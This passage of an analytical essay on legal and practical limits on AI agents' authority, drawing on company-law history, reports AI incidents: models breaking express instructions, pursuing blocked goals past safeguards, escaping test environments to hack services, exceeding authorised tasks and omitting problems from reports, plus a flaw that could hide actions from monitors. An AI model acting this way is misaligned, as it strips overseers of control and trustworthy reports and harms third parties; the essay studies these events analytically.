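Anthropic's February study comes closest to measuring the breadth of tasks, because it rated how complex they were. Among actions that customers' software took through Anthropic's public API, a person was involved in some way in 87 percent of those on the simplest tasks and 67 percent of those on highly complex ones. But a complex task can still be narrow. Writing a compiler for a given language has a clearer goal than keeping a business supplied, though it may take thousands of steps.

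Developers' advice to users gives a better idea of what a broad instruction looks like. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes OpenAI's guide to using that model. For long tasks, the guide advises users to state the outcome they want and which decisions they want to make themselves. Its sample instructions tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. The model should stop if the scope changes substantially, if it is blocked or if the user has to decide something, and it should check before doing anything irreversible or destructive.

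This resembles the Uniform Power of Attorney Act's list of acts that an agent may perform only with an express grant of authority. The Act names those acts, however, while the model has to determine whether an action is irreversible. The guide shows only what OpenAI recommends, and users may write something quite different.

### Relaxed limits and broken limits

A user who turns off approval requests relaxes a limit, whereas an AI agent that does something its developer has forbidden breaks a limit that is still in force, as Humble did when he bought cigars for the Victoria Hotel. The incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 mostly involved broken limits, so they are not evidence that it had given its models more permission. OpenAI usually responded by tightening the rules.

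OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an internal model built to work unattended for very long periods. In one experiment, the model was instructed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's instructions were for participants to publish their results on GitHub, and the model did so. This is an easy case under the agency rules because the restriction was express. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the technique and used it in their own entries.

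In another test, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and kept trying after a safeguard blocked it. OpenAI points out that every step in a long sequence can look acceptable even if nobody would approve the result. A buyer who splits a large order to keep each part under his spending limit exploits the same weakness.

OpenAI paused access to the model, then trained it to retain instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause the work and alert the user, who may let it continue after a false alarm. When OpenAI replayed some earlier situations, the monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to shut down every process it could on a machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited access, and by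 20 July it had seen no serious evasion of the new safeguards in several weeks.

In a more serious incident that month, other models broke out of their controlled environment during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI said it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards. OpenAI's largest planned training runs were still on hold in mid-August.

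On 20 September, an AI agent in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped letting them use tools.

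This pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October under a stricter limit that barred internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

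METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one involved in the September incident. OpenAI had planned to release it in October for complex work with less human help. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, or did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

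According to Mint, OpenAI had made the model less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult, and had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised acts. Users want an agent that doesn't give up easily, but such an agent may also keep going when it reaches a limit on what it is allowed to do.

How well a model appears to respect its limits depends heavily on the test. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model released before the shelved one, describes a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gave models a difficult or impossible task to see whether they would go beyond the authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet Mint reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks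 in simulations. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score therefore doesn't show that it stays within its limits in other circumstances.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after announcing it was shelving 6.1. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI used the time to establish stronger safeguards. OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the new model about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But the new model was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, which makes good results less reassuring.

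Incomplete reports matter more when the user no longer approves each action. The Swedish pension fund left its notes with the bank partly because the bank had understated the danger. A user who checks only an agent's final report can be misled in a similar way if the agent leaves out a problem.

### Businesses outside software

These figures don't measure how much authority an ordinary business gives an AI agent. Anthropic's February study included 998,481 actions taken through its public programming interface, and nearly half were for software engineering. Customer service, sales, finance and online commerce each made up no more than a few percent.

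The study counted actions rather than businesses, so a firm whose agent edits files all day carries more weight than one whose agent places a single large order. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73 percent of the actions, and that only 0.8 percent were irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also couldn't always distinguish real transactions from tests, or see whether an employee reviewed the work later.

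Independent research has not filled the gap. Jellyfish Research is not an AI developer, but its *AI Agent Autonomy* too relies on Claude Code records, which it combines with data on programmers' output. It concentrates on the agents with the longest turns, which are the least typical.

Programmers can usually test an agent's work before anyone relies on it, and restore an earlier version if it fails. This makes it easier for them to stop approving each step. The bakery owner can't undo a sugar order as easily once the mill has accepted it, so she may have good reason to keep approving orders even if programmers have stopped approving their agents' steps.

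## Does the end of ultra vires predict looser limits on AI?

The figures from 2025 and 2026 show users approving fewer of their AI agents' actions, but they reveal little about how broadly people word the tasks. Company law offers a much longer record of limits that gave way, and it is tempting to read that record as a forecast. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Limits on companies' purposes fell under certain pressures.
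2. The same pressures act on the mandates that people give AI agents.
3. So those mandates will loosen too.

Five pressures helped end ultra vires. Companies missed profitable business that their stated objects did not cover, and their lawyers drafted objects so broad that they excluded nothing. Suppliers lost money because of limits they had never read. States competed for company registrations by dropping limits, and lawmakers came to rely on other controls.

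Some people who write about AI describe this history as an escape. They treat a company as an early artificial intelligence because a group of people can solve problems that no member could solve alone. In their account, early American charters contained companies by fixing their purpose and lifespan. They say companies escaped these limits by forming trusts, then built monopolies and company towns, and left people to defend themselves with antitrust law and unions.

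The trusts are a poor example of escaping legal limits, though. Courts in New York and Ohio used the charter limits against them, and the owners got what they wanted only when New Jersey's legislature changed its law. People loosened the limits because they expected to profit. So far, people also loosen the limits on AI agents, since users and developers choose the settings. That could change if, as Kolt (2026) expects in *Superintelligence and Law*, advanced AI agents help write and interpret law, including the rules that govern them.

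### Missed business and broad wording

An AI agent with a narrow mandate will miss opportunities, as companies with narrow objects did. If the bakery's agent may buy only from listed mills, it must pass up half-price sugar from a wholesaler. But the owner can approve that one purchase from her phone without changing the list, whereas a British company in 1930 needed a court to confirm a change to its objects. Since exceptions are so much easier to make for an AI agent, there is less reason to abolish the limit.

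Limits on AI agents are more likely to loosen if users respond to refusals by rewriting the limits instead of granting exceptions. Many Claude Code users have written standing rules that let almost any command run without approval, which suggests that they would rather not be asked again. But those rules cover technical steps, and a user can waive approval of every step while keeping the task narrow.

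An instruction such as "do whatever you think will help the business" is the AI counterpart of catch-all drafting. It resembles the clause in *Bell Houses*, which let the directors decide what their company's business included. The House of Lords felt bound to give effect to broad objects clauses even when it disliked them. A developer has no such obligation to a user's broad instruction, and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode ignores rules that would allow nearly everything. To find out whether instructions are getting broader, a researcher would have to compare those that the same users wrote for similar tasks a year or two apart.

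### Limits that outsiders had not read

Britain's 1972 reform protected people like the coke supplier in *Beauforte*, who lost his claim because of an objects clause he had never seen. AI agents currently create few such victims. The law treats the software as its user's tool, so if a bakery's AI agent exceeds a private limit, a mill that accepts its ordinary-looking order can normally still hold the bakery to it. Legislators therefore have no comparable reason to abolish limits on AI agents.

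The pressure to loosen limits would return if users could disown any order that fell outside a recorded mandate, because suppliers would then have to check the record or bear the loss. A run of court cases that suppliers lost for this reason would be evidence that the pressure had returned.

### Other controls in place of the old one

Auto mode is the clearest counterpart to this pressure, because Anthropic replaced the user's approval with a check by an automated classifier. Whether that leaves an agent freer overall depends on how well the classifier works. In Anthropic's own experiment, it stopped many more dangerous commands than the human testers did. But when ministers stopped approving English councils' borrowing and relied on a professional code, the code did not prevent the losses at Thurrock and Woking.

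So removing a limit does not always weaken control, and evidence that users have dropped one safeguard is not enough to support step 3. A fair test would compare, before and after the change, how often agents did something their users did not want.

### Bayern's company without members

Charter competition is harder to match, because an AI agent has no charter. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, has shown how one might acquire the benefits of a charter through a *limited liability company*, or LLC. This is an American form of company whose owners, called members, set most of its internal rules in a private contract known as the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

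1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a named piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the equipment the software runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The software is still not a legal person, but the LLC is, and it can own a house, sign contracts and sue, acting on the software's decisions. Burri (2016), in *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence*, reports that he, Bayern and four other scholars studied English, German and Swiss law and found several ways to use existing company law for the same purpose.

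The fourth step is the controversial one. Scherer (2018) replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* that an LLC stops being an LLC once it has no members. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern answers that a definition does not override the operative parts of a statute, and that New York's own rules provide for an LLC to continue for a time without members. Virginia allows people to form an LLC with no members. The uniform act that many states follow dissolves an LLC after 90 days without a member, but Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. Even after dissolution, the LLC still exists while it is being wound up.

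Bayern is persuasive on the definitions but less so on what a court would do, since some of the provisions he cites were written for shelf companies awaiting their first owner, as he acknowledges. He offers other routes if the fourth step fails. Two LLCs can each become the only member of the other. Or the founder can recruit 1,000 scattered strangers as members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them to promise to vote no. At most 980 could then vote for a change, so the software would stay in charge despite the human members.

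Bayern also asks what a court could sensibly do afterwards. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. If the court undid the sale, it would have to decide who gets the house and the money, although nobody had been cheated. Courts faced the same difficulty with void contracts in company law.

His technique does not have to loosen limits on AI. The founder could write an operating agreement that confines the LLC to brokering data storage, then leave, so that no member remains to widen its purpose. That purpose clause would be stricter than almost any company's today, but there would also be no member to enforce it.

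### LoPucki's argument from charter competition

Bayern wrote in an earlier article that legislatures could easily amend their LLC statutes if they disliked the result. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) replies that competition among states for charters would stop them. A state that banned algorithmic entities (legal entities with no human controller) would lose fees and look unfriendly to business, and founders would register elsewhere. LoPucki expects the competition to end in no meaningful regulation.

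The argument depends on a company being able to register anywhere, do business almost anywhere, and remain under the company law of the place where it registered. In *Centros* (1999), the European Court of Justice held that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of a British company that did no business in Britain, even though its founders had avoided Denmark's stricter capital rules by registering it in Britain.

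A company can also move after it registers. LoPucki surveyed eight places outside the United States and asked whether a company could enter or leave by selling its assets to a new company, by merging or by converting. Only China and Japan ruled out all three.

Regulators might not know which companies to look at. LoPucki cites an experiment in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms that set up companies. They reported that 22 percent of the firms required no identity documents.

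LoPucki thought prevention would take four legal changes: direct regulation of advanced AI systems, a ban on algorithmic control of companies, compulsory disclosure of companies' real owners, and international tracing of money as it moves. He doubted these would come in time. A disclosure bill had been before Congress for nearly a decade, and one forecast had given the 2016 version a 1 percent chance of passing.

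Congress did pass a disclosure law in January 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. Although LoPucki was too pessimistic about Congress, the outcome for American companies was close to what he expected.

Some very lax states failed to attract companies, but that does not refute him. South Dakota lost to Delaware partly because ordinary businesses wanted good courts as well as weak rules. Someone who wants a company with no human controller may not care about the courts, and needs only one state to allow it. Bayern makes the same point in favour of his own technique.

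LoPucki's argument is weaker as a forecast for AI agents in general, most of which work for a user and have no company of their own. No law requires others to accept whatever limits a developer chooses for an agent. Amazon can block a shopping assistant, and a government can apply its own consumer law to one. Company charters are recognised in other jurisdictions because governments agreed to honour them, but governments have made no such agreement about AI agents.

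Competition between developers is a closer counterpart to charter competition. A user who finds one agent too cautious can switch to another, or run an open-weight model and write its instructions herself. The parallel would hold if customers left whenever a developer tightened its limits and rivals then relaxed theirs. But a developer will sometimes give up a release because a model exceeds its authority, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though it released a replacement seven weeks later.

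### What ended and what survived

Step 1 combines two separate changes. The law stopped treating contracts outside a company's purpose as void, and founders stopped giving their companies narrow purposes. British directors must still obey an objects clause if there is one, and shareholders in both countries can still sue over a breach. Someone who gives an AI agent a narrow mandate is in a similar position to those shareholders. She has to pay the outsider the agent dealt with, but the mandate still defines what the agent was supposed to do, and she may have a claim against a firm that ran the agent for her.

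If only the first change counts, the history predicts nothing new, because AI agents already bind their users to most orders outside the mandate. But a duty to respect a company's purpose means little when the purpose is "any lawful act or activity", and most founders now choose wording like that or leave the purpose open. So in practice the limit inside the company disappeared too, although the law would still enforce one if founders wrote it. This second change matters for AI mandates, and it came more from missed business and lawyers' drafting habits than from suppliers' losses.

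Shareholders who gave up narrow purposes also kept the protection of directors' legal duties and criminal liability, which a user of AI agents may lack. A director with unrestricted objects still owes the company loyalty and care and can go to prison for fraud, whereas software owes no duties and can't be punished. This makes looser mandates riskier for AI agents, though not less likely, so a sensible user has more reason to keep a purpose limit than a shareholder did.

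Watson (2021), in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, gives a reason to think the contrast is smaller than it looks. She argues that corporations have been separate from the people behind them since the seventeenth century, when the board of the English East India Company came to serve the shareholders' capital rather than the shareholders themselves. If so, replacing a human board with software would be less radical than it seems. But her history concerns whose interests a board serves, and the East India Company's directors were still people whom a court could fine or jail.

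A better reply is to find somebody else who can pay. Watson summarises a proposal by John Armour and Horst Eidenmueller for companies with no human directors. The law would make such a company act within certain conditions, hold it liable when its software fails, and require it to insure against that liability. The insurance matters because a company that owns £10,000 and does £1 million of damage can pay its victims only £10,000. An insurer covering the rest would want to know what the software was allowed to do, and could charge more for a broad mandate.

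### Stopping an order before it goes out

Judges usually applied the ultra vires rule after the parties had signed a contract. A software limit can block an AI agent's order before it reaches the supplier, so there is no contract to undo and the supplier has no cause for complaint. The old rule's harshness to outsiders is therefore not an argument against a limit that works this way.

A company might trade for fifty years without anyone raising its objects clause, but a software check can run on every step an agent takes. If an agent takes 2,000 steps a day and the check wrongly stops 1 percent of them, the user would face 20 needless interruptions a day and would soon look for a way to turn the check off. A limit enforced in advance therefore has to be accurate, or users will not keep it. Software is most accurate at checking listed acts and amounts, and much worse at judging whether a purchase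 serves "the business", so price ceilings and lists of suppliers will probably last longer than limits by purpose.

### Limits that somebody could insist on

Narrow purposes survive in some settings. Lenders still restrict what a company that owns a single building may do, and pension funds still write investment guidelines. In both cases, somebody stood to lose from a wider mandate and could withhold the money unless the mandate was narrow. The same could happen with AI agents. A bank might refuse to connect an agent to an account unless the user sets a spending limit, and a shop might turn away an agent that has no record of its authority.

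Many of the people an AI agent could harm never get the chance to insist on limits by contract, because they have no dealings with its user beforehand. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to anything when OpenAI's models broke in. Only a legislature or a regulator can require limits that protect strangers. A contract may also protect less than it seems to, as the lenders to General Growth's shopping centres found when the group replaced the independent managers they had relied on.

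The company history therefore supports a narrower forecast than the one in step 3. Purpose limits are likely to loosen where the user alone bears the risk and finds them a nuisance, and to last where a bank, an insurer or the law can require them. This forecast would be weakened if users kept narrow mandates even when they could widen them without any disadvantage, or if banks and insurers stopped asking for limits while still exposed to the losses.

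### A purpose-bound company in Cyprus

A few writers want to bring purpose limits back for companies that AI systems run. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) offers a middle path between Bayern's account of what the law allows and LoPucki's warning about it. An AI system would run the daily business of an operating company, which could sign contracts and own assets. A holding company controlled by a human would own the operating company, act as its director, and have the power to veto decisions or shut the business down. Brensing is developing a pilot in Cyprus.

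The operating company's articles would contain the purpose limits. Half of its net profit would go to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy on AI governance, including possible legal recognition of AI systems, and the company would keep the rest. The articles would ban weapons work, breaches of human rights and anything that contradicts the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The company would publish quarterly reports and undergo an annual outside audit. A breach of criminal law or an unjustified, systematic departure from the purpose would immediately suspend the AI system's control.

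Unlike the objects in *Ashbury*, these clauses do not name a business, so nobody would need a catch-all clause to widen the company's purpose. The company could sell insurance one year and run taxis the next, as long as it divided the profit correctly and avoided the banned activities. An auditor can check the 50 percent split and probably the weapons ban, but the development goals are so general that the managers could defend most ventures as consistent with at least one of them.

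Enforcement is the weaker part of the plan. Cyprus belongs to the European Union, where a contract generally binds a company even if it falls outside the company's objects. The clauses would therefore work mainly inside the company, whose only shareholder is the holding company. Brensing would allow changes only after a public justification, a consultation and an external review, but describes the penalty for arbitrary changes as reputational and only potentially legal. A lender to a single-building company can call in its loan when the borrower breaks the limits. The plan would be stronger if an outsider, such as an insurer, had a comparable right.

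Brensing also describes the holding company as ultimately liable. But a shareholder does not normally owe its subsidiary's debts, and Brensing relies on courts to make an exception where someone has used the structure to evade legal obligations. A written guarantee from the holding company would be a more dependable way to make it liable.

### Companies that AI systems may run for any lawful purpose

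*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts from the problem of working out which AI system did something. In its opening example, set in 2030, a user lets an assistant speed up her home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems. Three months later the FBI comes to her door because her home network has been using a defence contractor's network, and nobody can tell which program decided to do this.

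Their solution is the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, which is owned by identifiable people and run by AI systems. Each A-corp has a secure digital certificate. The owner gives it to an AI manager, which can pass on narrower permissions to other AI systems. An act without the certificate does not legally count as the A-corp's. Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough owners to adopt the form voluntarily. LoPucki's argument suggests one reason, which is that an owner who wanted to stay hidden would choose an ordinary LLC.

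An A-corp has no purpose limit. Its manager may use the certificate for anything the law permits, which is the position Delaware's company law eventually reached. Arbel and colleagues instead rely on the A-corp's property to restrain the AI system that controls it. The system needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so it should avoid conduct that would make the A-corp pay damages. This works less well if the A-corp has few assets, or if the AI system has nearly completed its goal and will have little use for money afterwards.

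The certificate could nevertheless enforce a narrow mandate better than an objects clause did. Suppose the bakery's A-corp has a certificate that can approve only orders under £5,000 for food supplies. If the agent tried to buy a taxi van, the certificate would not approve the order. The dealer would have no contract, much like the suppliers in *Beauforte*, but he could learn this in a second by checking the certificate.

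This would not settle whether the agent acted for a proper purpose. The agent could buy £4,000 of flour to resell to a friend of its developer, and the certificate would show that it had authority to do so, just as Rolled Steel had the power to give a guarantee that served only Mr Shenkman. An owner tired of refusals might also bring back catch-all drafting by changing the settings to allow any supplier and any amount. The certificate would then show that the agent had authority to do anything.

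### Acts that general words would not cover

A legislature could deal with catch-all drafting by providing that general words do not authorise certain acts. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act does this for gifts and changes of beneficiary. A similar list for companies run by AI might include borrowing, changing the AI system's own permissions and forming new companies. Without a rule on forming companies, an AI system confined to one purpose could set up a second company with no such limit. Bayern, quoted by LoPucki, compares legal personhood to fire because anyone who has it can pass it on.

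The law could also grant only part of a company's usual capacity. *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems* (Schirmer 2019) proposes partial legal capacity as a status halfway between an object and a legal person. If a statute fixed the extent of that capacity, a founder could not widen it by drafting broader terms. But an act outside it might again be void, and the legislature would have to decide how to protect suppliers who did not know about the limit.

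Charter competition could weaken both ideas if only the place of registration applies them, because a founder who disliked the list would register somewhere without one. To prevent this, the countries and states where these companies do business would have to apply the rules to every company that trades there, wherever it registered. LoPucki notes that American states have considerable power to set conditions for companies from elsewhere, subject to the constitutional protection of interstate commerce, but have mostly left such companies to the law of the place that chartered them.
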